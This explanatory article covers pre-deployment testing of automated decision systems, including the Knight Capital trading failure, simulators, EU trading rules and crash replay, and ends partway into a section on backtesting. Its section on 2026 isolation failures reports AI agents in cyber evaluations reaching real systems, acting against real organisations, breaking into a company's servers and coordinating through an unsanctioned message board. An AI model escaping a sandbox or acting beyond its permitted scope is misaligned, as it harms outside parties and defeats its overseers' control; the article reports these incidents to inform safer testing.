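# Testing automated decision systems before live use in high-stakes, time-pressured settings

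## What these systems decide, and how they are tested before use

An automated decision system is software that turns incoming data into a decision, or into a recommendation that a person acts on, without a fresh human analysis each time. Such systems brake cars, tell pilots to climb or descend, send share orders to exchanges and warn emergency dispatchers of a likely cardiac arrest. A wrong decision can kill people or lose large sums of money within minutes, so developers and regulators try to find faults before live use. They simulate the outside world, replay recorded cases, search automatically for failures, ask people to attack the system, and run it on live data with its output hidden. Each method misses some faults. For example, testing the new software, the most obvious check, could not have found the fault behind a well-documented trading failure in 2012.

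### The Knight Capital failure

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million through an error in its automated order router. The main public account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The router, SMARS, received a customer's "parent" order and sent it to exchanges as one or more "child" orders.

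Knight had written new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which opened that morning. The code reused a flag (a yes/no setting) that had once switched on an older function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg originally kept a running count of the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if anything called it, even once the parent order was filled.

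SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one and no second person checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost about $10 million a minute.

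From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the orders started going out, the technology team left SMARS connected to the market while it looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

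Testing the new code alone could not have exposed this fault, because the new code worked on every server that had it. It came from the combination of an old function, a reused flag, an untested change from seven years earlier and one server that differed from the rest. The SEC suggested two modest safeguards, a check of the installation by a second technician and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Sending flagged test orders through copies of all eight servers as installed should also have exposed the fault. Although Knight installed the code in stages, presumably no server received a flagged customer order before the exchange programme began on 1 August, so the staging would not have worked as a limited release. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

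The *system under test* is the exact version of a system, including its settings, that a test covers. By that definition, Knight was running two different systems on 1 August and had tested at most one of them.

### Four systems and what they decide

The Knight failure did not depend on machine learning, and the term "automated decision system" does not require it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for official decisions about people, covers everything from fixed rules to advanced AI, including software that only gives an officer a score or recommendation. Including such software matters here because two of the four systems below normally act through a person.

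An automated driving system does all the driving, including steering, braking and choosing lanes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) ties each system to an *operational design domain*, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as particular places, times of day, weather or types of road. A car that drives well in its domain may be useless outside it, so test results from one domain do not apply to another.

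An aircraft collision-avoidance system detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew how to avoid a collision. According to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), it issues a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and a resolution advisory, an instruction to manoeuvre vertically, 15 to 35 seconds before. Pilots often do not respond exactly as intended to TCAS II, the common version. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* proposes to solve this by linking the advisory to the autopilot, as Airbus has done.

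A trading algorithm decides what to buy or sell or, in the case of SMARS, how to split an order and where to send the pieces. It acts without a person approving each order.

Emergency services in Copenhagen have used software that analyses the conversation between caller and dispatcher for signs of cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crosses a threshold, the software puts an alert on the dispatcher's screen, but the dispatcher may ignore it.

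### What makes them hard to test

A system is live when it receives inputs from the world as events happen and its output can affect those events. Under time pressure, every decision also has a deadline. The European regulation lists emergency braking and lane-keeping as functions that work over milliseconds, and overtaking as one that works over seconds. A flight crew with 15 seconds left has no time to redo the analysis behind an advisory, and a dispatcher has little more time. In the Copenhagen trial, the software's alert came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest.

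A person may therefore be present but unable to correct an error. Knight's main monitoring tool relied entirely on people to notice trouble, but it did not show them the limits they were supposed to enforce, and it lagged when volumes were high. Senior staff saw strange positions build up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

High stakes mean that the harm from an error is large and often permanent, as when a patient dies for lack of resuscitation. Financial errors can also harm people other than the party at fault. In 75 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than a fifth of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

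Serious failures are also usually too rare to find by chance. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the Copenhagen software on 108,607 recorded emergency calls from 2014. Only 918 were cardiac arrests eligible for the analysis, and the software missed 146 of them. Someone drawing calls at random would have found one miss in about 740 calls, which is fairly frequent. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out that failures can be extremely rare in the mature aircraft and driving systems to which engineers apply such tests. How many clean runs would rule out a given failure rate is a separate statistical question.

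### The parts of a test

Corso and colleagues divide a test into the system, its environment, the disturbances a tester introduces and a safety property the system should have. All four examples can be divided the same way. The entries below are illustrations, and a real test plan would list many more.

| System under test | Environment | Inputs the tester varies | Rule for judging failure |
|---|---|---|---|
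| Driving system | Road, weather, other road users | A pedestrian who steps out; low sun in a camera | The car hits someone |
| Collision-avoidance system | Other aircraft, both crews | Flight paths; sensor noise; a slow pilot | The aircraft come too close |
| Order router | Exchanges, incoming orders | Flagged orders; late reports of executions | The router trades more shares than the customer ordered |
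| Emergency-call software | Caller, dispatcher, telephone line | Background noise; a caller who cannot reach the patient | No alert for an arrest that a medical registry confirms |

The rule for judging failure has to be exact enough for a computer to apply. For aircraft, the survey gives the condition that at no time may the horizontal separation *d*<sub>h</sub> be below 500 feet while the vertical separation *d*<sub>v</sub> is below 100 feet:

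always not (*d*<sub>h</sub> < 500 and *d*<sub>v</sub> < 100)

Two aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally satisfy the rule if they are 150 feet apart vertically, but break it if they are 90 feet apart vertically, regardless of what happens next.

Whether a system passes a test can depend on which rule it is tested against. On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* reports that National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators found the jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory because of its built-in altitude limits. That behaviour would have passed a test against the design specification but failed one against the separation rule. The NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports better alerts from a newer system, ACAS Xa, and concludes that its altitude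 limits could be lower.

### The usual order of methods

Developers generally begin with tests that cannot harm anyone, then gradually expose the system to real conditions as evidence builds up. They first run it in a sandbox, a test environment where its actions cannot affect the real world. There they can replay recorded events, connect the system to a simulator that responds to its actions, search for failures automatically, and have people attack the system. Later, they run a silent trial, in which the system receives live data but its output stays hidden and has no effect. They then release the system on a limited scale, such as on a few streets or for a small share of orders, and monitor it both during this stage and in general use.

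International rules now support part of this order for cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle-standards forum adopted them in June 2026. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must then monitor performance on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises a proposed UN technical regulation on the subject, also lists a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

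People can agree on the stages of testing without agreeing on when a system has passed them. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), a study with 21 practitioners at a car maker, found that the field still lacks established processes and acceptance criteria. One of the two questions the practitioners rated highest was how to argue that testing is complete when a single learned model does the driving from end to end. The researchers found 16 relevant studies on ways to test such systems but only one on the question of completeness.

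Each later stage of testing is meant to include real-world conditions that the earlier stages left out. In Copenhagen, the software detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests in recordings from 2014 and 85.0% in live calls during 2018 and 2019, so the test on recordings was a good guide to its live accuracy. But that test could not show how dispatchers would react to an alert. Among arrests that the software flagged in the live trial, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that Blomberg and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

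### Adversarial tests, benchmarks and proofs

In adversarial testing, a person or program deliberately searches for inputs that make a system fail. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes an adversary that chooses a sequence of disturbances to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. Song and colleagues found that different papers use the terms "safety-critical", "adversarial", "risky" and "failure" for scenarios with the same broad aim of producing hard cases.

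A benchmark, by contrast, measures average performance over a fixed set of cases. The Copenhagen software's 84.1% is such an average, and it is useful for comparison with the dispatchers, who recognised about 72%. But among the arrests that the dispatchers had missed, where help would be worth most, the software detected only about 45%. An adversarial tester would start with those calls and try to learn what they have in common. Because the tester selects cases this way, the failure rate in the test no longer resembles the failure rate in use. A system that fails ten of a hundred hand-picked cases may fail one in a million cases in use, or one in fifty.

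Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system has some property for every input the model allows. It can show that failures of a given type do not exist, which no finite number of ordinary tests can do for a complex system. For this reason, the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats formal methods separately from failure analysis by sampling. However, Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that although engineers could verify properties of small neural networks, networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large and would need to be tested as black boxes, using only their inputs and outputs.

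A proof also applies to the installed system only as far as the model matches that system. Knight could in principle have proved that its new code never traded more shares than a customer had ordered, and the eighth server would still have run Power Peg. An adversarial test can run on the installed software or an exact copy, and needs no model of its internals. The test environment must be realistic enough that a failure there would also occur on a real exchange or road, and isolated enough that the failure does no damage.

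## Test environments: sandboxes, simulators and isolation from live systems

Each part of the live setting that engineers add to a test environment makes the results more believable, but it may also create another way for a test to do real damage. Much of the design work is deciding which parts to copy, which to simulate and which to cut off.

### Building the environment

An order router like Knight's is a convenient example because its surroundings are almost entirely software. Engineers first build test copies of its interfaces with customers and exchanges. These accept and return the same messages in the same format, including rejections, duplicates and reports that arrive out of order, so the router can run unmodified. If engineers have to alter the router to run it in the sandbox, they are no longer testing the system that will go live.

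Engineers put a market simulator behind the interfaces. Its core is a matching engine, which keeps a list of offers to buy and sell and pairs them by the exchange's rules. A crude simulator plays back past prices and assumes that all the router's orders go through at those prices. In this open-loop test, the router's actions do not change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the router's purchases use up the shares on offer, push the price up and may prompt simulated traders to respond. The difference matters most when something goes badly wrong. For example, an open-loop test would have shown none of the price moves that Knight's orders caused.

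The environment also needs a clock that all components share and a load generator that sends messages at a rate the tester chooses. Without the load generator, engineers learn only how the router behaves when traffic is light.

Finally, the test setup has to keep the router's orders from reaching a real exchange. A "test mode" setting inside the router is weak protection, since a fault in the router can defeat it. Giving the test machines no network route to a live exchange, and no credentials that would work on one, is safer. Exchanges can help by offering test symbols, which are made-up securities that firms can trade for practice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues, including exchanges, to keep their test facilities strictly separate from their live systems or open them only outside trading hours.

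### Correct decisions that arrive too late

Many simulators stop the simulated clock while the system under test is computing. Engineers like this because they can repeat a failure exactly and get the same result on a slow laptop as on a fast server. But it also makes every decision instantaneous in simulated time, so the tests can miss faults that occur when the system takes too long to decide.

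Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The car can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is *v*²/2*a*, or 15 metres, so it has 5 metres to spare and covers them in a third of a second. In general, the time available before the brakes must bite is

*t* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian, *v* the speed and *a* the braking rate. With the clock stopped, the software decides to brake fully and the car halts 5 metres short. On the real car, with a busy street to process, the same software takes half a second to reach the same decision. The car travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. A tester who compared only the decisions would find them identical.

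The relevant delay runs from an event to the system's physical response, so it includes the sensor, any queue, the computation, the network and the brakes or other machinery. The average delay is a poor guide because it can hide rare late decisions. If a system makes 20 decisions a second and one in a thousand misses its deadline, it misses one every 50 seconds on average. Most will be harmless, but crowded scenes often take longer to process, so late decisions may be concentrated where they do the most harm.

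Queues can produce long delays from small overloads. A router that can process 10,000 messages a second and receives 15,000 a second for two seconds builds up a backlog of 10,000, and the last message waits one second. The router may then send an order based on a price that is a second out of date. A load generator that delivers the same messages evenly over ten seconds won't reveal this delay. One that waits for each reply before sending the next message often won't reveal it either, because it slows down whenever the router does.

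One remedy is to measure computing times on the real hardware and add them to the simulated clock. Another is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect the actual onboard computer to simulated sensors and run everything at normal speed. Such testing is slow and expensive, so developers tend to run most cases on the simulated clock and repeat a selection in real time. That selection should include the busiest cases and those that came closest to failure.

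### Checking the simulator against reality

Even with correct timing, a simulator may behave differently from the real world. The usual check is to start it from the conditions of a recorded event, give it the same inputs and measure how far its output drifts from the recording. For a car, the measure might be the average gap between the simulated and real positions, or the difference in the closest distance to a pedestrian. A small average gap is reassuring but not sufficient, because a 30-centimetre error that would be harmless on an empty road can turn a near miss into a collision.

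A simulator's safety verdicts are worth comparing with the results of real-world tests of the same scenarios. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, generated pedestrian-crossing scenarios in a simulator and repeated a selection on a test track with a real self-driving car. They found that 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

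More than a third of the simulated failures did not recur on the track, and investigating such false alarms wastes engineers' time. About 7% of the simulated passes turned out to be unsafe, and a team that relied on the simulator alone would have missed them. These percentages come from a small number of track runs with one car and one type of scenario, so they are not general error rates for simulators. They do show why a developer should test some simulated passes on the track, as well as the failures.

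Market simulators are harder to validate because markets have no equivalent of a test track. A firm can check that its simulator reproduces the price swings and trading volumes of past days, but those records include only other traders' reactions to what the firm did. They cannot show how the same traders would have reacted to a large erroneous order, which is what a tester would most like to know. This may be one reason European regulators combine testing with limits on what an algorithm can do once it is live.

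### The European rules for trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, sets out what an investment firm must do before and after deploying a trading algorithm. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off when necessary. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. Software that only suggests trades for a person to place by hand is exempt.

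*Conformance testing* checks that the firm's system interacts as intended with the exchange's matching logic and correctly processes the data it downloads. The firm must run these tests when it first connects as a member, when the exchange makes a material change to its own systems, and before each deployment or material update of the algorithm. A pass shows that the exchange receives orders and interprets them as the firm intended, but an algorithm can pass and still buy far too many shares.

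The firm must test for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading in an environment separate from *production*, where its algorithms trade live. The regulation defines production broadly to include order routing, market data, databases, risk controls and post-trade processing, as well as the hardware and software that traders use. This list can also serve as a checklist of what a realistic test environment should copy. The firm may use its own test environment or one supplied by an exchange or vendor, but it stays responsible for the testing.

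Keeping the test environment separate protects the market from the test, but the test and live environments may then differ. Only seven of Knight's eight servers would have matched a clean test copy. RTS 6 partly addresses this by requiring firms to review any material change to production before making it, and to record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A firm could follow these rules and still miss a failed installation unless somebody compared the servers afterwards.

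As part of a yearly self-assessment, the firm must also run a *stress test*, separate from its pre-deployment tests. It runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received during the previous six months, and at twice its highest trading volume over the same period. The test must also cover the firm's controls, such as the kill function and order limits, because a control that works under normal conditions may be too slow under heavy load.

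The regulation does not state whether the "highest number" means the busiest day or the busiest second, and the choice can determine the test result. Suppose a firm handled 12 million messages on its busiest day, with a peak of 9,000 in one second. If it doubles the daily figure and spreads 24 million messages evenly over a trading day of eight and a half hours, the load is about 780 a second, less than a tenth of the peak the system has already handled. Doubling the busiest second gives 18,000 a second, and of the two tests, only this one would show much about how the system handles queues and deadlines.

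The *kill function* lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all exchanges. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling does not undo completed trades, so it would not have removed the positions Knight had already built up. It also may not stop a faulty algorithm from sending new orders, so the firm needs a way to switch the algorithm off as well.

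Finally, RTS 6 requires *controlled deployment*. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of exchanges it uses. According to the recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, firms should set cautious limits and monitor the algorithm more closely even if it has already worked well at another exchange. Of all these measures, controlled deployment depends least on a good simulator, because it limits the losses from any faults that testing missed.

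### What ESMA expects in 2026

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, has since explained how it interprets these rules. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (26 February 2026) is not binding, but it sets out what national supervisors should look for. It follows a 2024 review of firms' controls, which regulators carried out after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms had controls on outgoing orders, but that firms ran them in different ways and not always robustly.

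Much of the advice concerns when a firm must test again. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It suggests that firms consider retesting when they change the decision rules, order types, risk limits or an outside data feed, retrain a machine-learning component, or move the algorithm to a new market.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If an algorithm's typical order grows by 4% at each monthly recalibration, it is 60% larger after a year, although no single step looks important. To catch this, a firm would need to compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not just the previous month's. The risk is greatest for models that learn from recent data, because they are designed to make small changes often.

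ESMA accepts that doubling the message count in a stress test is fairly simple, but that doubling the trading volume is harder because a full test runs from order creation to post-trade processing. Firms should therefore aim for "a reasonable level of assurance" on volume. ESMA does not specify whether the peak to be doubled is the busiest day or the busiest second.

When an algorithm splits a parent order into child orders, ESMA expects the firm to apply value or volume limits to both. This is directly relevant to the Knight failure, because a check on each child order alone would pass thousands of small, reasonable-looking orders that together far exceed what the customer wanted. ESMA also distinguishes compulsory "hard blocks", which traders cannot override on their own, from strongly recommended "soft blocks", which warn a trader and allow the order after a deliberate confirmation.

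RTS 6 has no rules specifically for AI, so ESMA relies on the general ones. Supervisors should ask how a firm has accounted for its use of AI in the annual self-assessment. Compliance staff must already have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, and ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. ESMA does not specify a test for explainability, so a firm with a large neural network would have to work out what counts as an adequate explanation, either alone or with its supervisor.

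A firm that buys its algorithm from a vendor remains fully responsible for compliance, so it needs enough access to the vendor's test records to judge them. Exchanges add little scrutiny, because the regulation on trading venues lets them accept a member's declaration that it has tested against disorderly trading without checking whether the tests were adequate.

### Isolation failures in 2026

To isolate a test, a trading firm has to stop known types of message from reaching known exchanges. Isolation is much harder when the system under test is an AI agent that can write code, use tools and look for routes out that its operators did not anticipate. In 2026 several organisations lost control of such tests. The agents were attempting cybersecurity tasks rather than making the kind of real-time decisions discussed so far, but the cases show how a sandbox can fail.

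The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies isolation along three axes, and a sandbox can be strong on one but weak on another. Tooling controls determine which tools a model can use and whether it can run code. Host controls stop the model from escaping to the machine that runs the test. Network controls govern its contact with other systems, including the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. The models therefore had access to live systems and false information about what their actions could affect.

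Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked where models also had access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those but found no further cases of similar or worse severity. As a precaution, Anthropic could have had each environment try to contact an outside address before the test and cancelled the run if the attempt succeeded, which would have taken much less effort.

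The UK incident had a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

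The models differed considerably. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. The only other case was in one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are small numbers from one difficult task. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but some agents went out of bounds even with the correct instructions.

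The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation, and it acknowledged that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

In July, some of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a sandbox, reached the internet and broke into another company's servers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). The company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. EconoTimes' *OpenAI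 tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, and staff must justify it under the policy AISI announced in August. AISI had also promised to check that each task is correctly specified and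 can be solved by the intended route. It describes this work as the first phase, so it is too early to judge how well the new controls work.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a firm that builds AI evaluations, argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, and that a test without it may understate what a model can do. This is a fair point, but an agent that only needs to download tools could get them from a local copy of the necessary software, without any outside connection. To find out what the agent could do with the whole internet available, the tester has to accept some risk or build a much larger simulation.

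Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), advises testers to limit permissions, use credentials that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The UK and Anthropic cases both support that advice, since a network block works even when instructions are missing or wrong. AISI had not explicitly told its agents to leave real people alone, because it thought safety training made such instructions unnecessary, and Anthropic's models had incorrect instructions.

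### Regulatory sandboxes and supervised real-world tests

A *regulatory sandbox*, under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, is a legal arrangement rather than a technical one. A developer builds and tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority. The authority gives guidance and, at the end, a report that the developer can use to help show compliance. Developers who follow the plan and the guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines under the Act, but they remain liable for damage to other people. The arrangement does not itself block the system's actions and may include supervised tests in the real world, so a developer may need a technical sandbox as well.

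Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests outside a regulatory sandbox for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The developer must get a test plan approved by the market surveillance authority, though approval can be tacit if the authority does not answer within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once by another six. Participants must generally give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

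As adopted in 2024, the Act required each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2026, and Article 60 was to apply from the same day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that would move several of the Act's deadlines. Anyone planning a test will therefore need to check the 2024 dates against the amended text.

These routes suit some fast, high-stakes systems better than others. The Act leaves most rules for cars and aircraft to those sectors' own legislation and excludes purely military systems. ESMA notes that AI-based trading is not currently on the high-risk list, so Article 60 does not cover it. Software that classifies emergency calls is on the list. Dispatchers can disregard its alerts, as in Copenhagen, but the consent condition is harder to meet, because it is difficult to see how someone calling about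 a cardiac arrest could consent before the software starts analysing the call.

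## Replaying rare cases

Past events are some of the most useful situations for testing a system. In a replay, engineers feed the system recorded data from a past event to see what it would have decided. The method suits events that are too rare to wait for. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, report that cars driven by software from Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, covered 6.1 million miles of public road in 2019 without a severe collision, meaning one with at least a 10% risk of serious injury. With replay, Waymo can test the same software in a fatal crash repeatedly.

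### From recording to verdict

When the safety driver of a test car takes over at a junction because the car seems about to pull out in front of another vehicle, engineers want to know whether the latest software would have caused a crash if the driver had not intervened. Answering this question is the best-known use of counterfactual simulation in testing self-driving cars, according to *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025). A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if a person or system had acted differently.

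Engineers choose the event and a starting point well before it. In its reconstructed crashes, Waymo started its car far enough back that the other vehicle was still out of sensor range. The engineers then restore the inputs, including camera images, laser-scanner returns and traffic signals, with their original timing. They also restore the system's starting state, such as its speed, its route and the objects it was already tracking. A driving system may need several video frames to recognise a pedestrian and estimate her speed, so a replay that starts with an empty memory can make a good system look slow. How fully engineers can restore the inputs and starting state depends on what the original system recorded.

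It is sensible to run the old version before the new one. If the old version does not repeat its recorded decisions, the replay is probably faulty. Engineers then run the new version several times, because driving software can respond differently to identical inputs. Waymo ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

The engineers next compare what the two versions decided and when. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they also need the ground truth, which is the correct decision judged by a rule independent of the system's output. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain why this can be hard to establish, using the example of a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor allows the movement and nothing else interferes, later data show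 whether it was safe. If the monitor makes the car brake, the data show only what happened after it braked. A safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the result may not settle the question.

### One second of earlier braking

The same difficulty arises whenever the new version departs from the recording. The recording is good evidence of what the system would have faced up to that moment, but afterwards other people might have acted differently. In the Copenhagen emergency calls, too, an earlier alert could change the dispatcher's next question and therefore the rest of the call.

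Imagine two cars travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 20 metres apart. In the recording, the front car starts to brake at 1 second and the rear car at 2 seconds, both at 6 metres per second squared. Their braking distances are equal, but the rear car travels 15 metres at full speed before it brakes, so it stops 5 metres short of the front car. When two cars have the same speed *v* and brake equally hard, the rear car avoids a collision if

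*g* > *v* × *τ*

where *g* is the initial gap and *τ* is the delay between the front car braking and the rear car braking.

The new software detects the hazard sooner and brakes at 0 seconds. In an open-loop replay, the rear car still brakes at 2 seconds, as recorded. It now brakes two seconds after the front car and would need a gap of more than 30 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the front car at about 39 km/h. In a closed-loop replay, a driver model controls the rear car and responds to what the front car now does.

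| Test | Front car brakes at | Rear car brakes at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | Rear car stops 5 m short |
| Open-loop replay | 0 s | 2.0 s | Collision at 39 km/h |
| Closed-loop replay, driver reacts in 1.0 s | 0 s | 1.0 s | Rear car stops 5 m short |
| Closed-loop replay, driver reacts in 1.5 s | 0 s | 1.5 s | Collision at 20 km/h |

The open-loop replay assumes that the rear driver would ignore a braking car for two seconds, so the new software gets the blame for a crash that an ordinary driver would probably have prevented. The closed-loop replay assumes a particular reaction time, and the outcome switches between a collision and no collision at 1.33 seconds. A reaction time of one second matches the recording, but the rear driver may have been reacting to the hazard itself rather than to the brake lights, in which case earlier braking might have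 come as a surprise. A careful tester would try a range of reaction times and report how many end in a collision.

The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" can be confusing. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the tested car moves freely and receives newly generated images, while every other vehicle follows the recording. Some researchers call this closed-loop testing because the car's decisions affect what it sees next. But the car behind still cannot react, so the hybrid would produce the same false crash as the open-loop replay above.

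*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such crashes are by running four driving models through reconstructed street scenes, once with recorded traffic and once with vehicles that kept to their recorded routes but braked when something blocked them. In 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with recorded traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car, which suggests that small departures from the recorded speed caused most of them.

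Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139. According to the paper's abstract, replay undercounts these collisions, but the difference could be due to chance. The four models ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although models next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate. Recorded traffic may therefore work nearly as well for ranking versions, but it would give a badly misleading crash rate.

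Li and colleagues did not test whether their rule-based reactive traffic behaves like real drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces such vehicles with ones trained on data, and reports more realistic and varied behaviour. The car-maker practitioners surveyed by Song and colleagues are also concerned about realism, and rated the question of how to validate a simulator's credibility 4.2 out of 5, just below their two highest-rated questions.

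Camera images cause a similar problem. Once the tested car leaves its recorded path, the original images show the street from the wrong position. Li and colleagues generate new images and check how well a driving model can still detect objects in them. They trust the images up to two or three metres to the side of the recorded path, depending on the driving model, and up to 10 degrees off its heading. With reactive traffic, only 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened within those limits. Poor images, rather than poor driving, may have caused some of the others.

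### Recorded prices

Traders call replay "backtesting" or "market replay". Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, describe it as by far the most common way to test a strategy. The market in these tests largely does not respond to the strategy's own trades, so a strategy may look better than it would in real trading.

The size of the error depends on the size of the order. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, give the usual empirical rule, known as the square-root law, for a large order that a firm splits into smaller ones:

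*I* = *σ* × *Y* × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *I* is the expected price change as a fraction of the price, *σ* the stock's daily volatility, *Q* the size of the order, *V* the day's trading volume and *Y* a constant of about 0.5.

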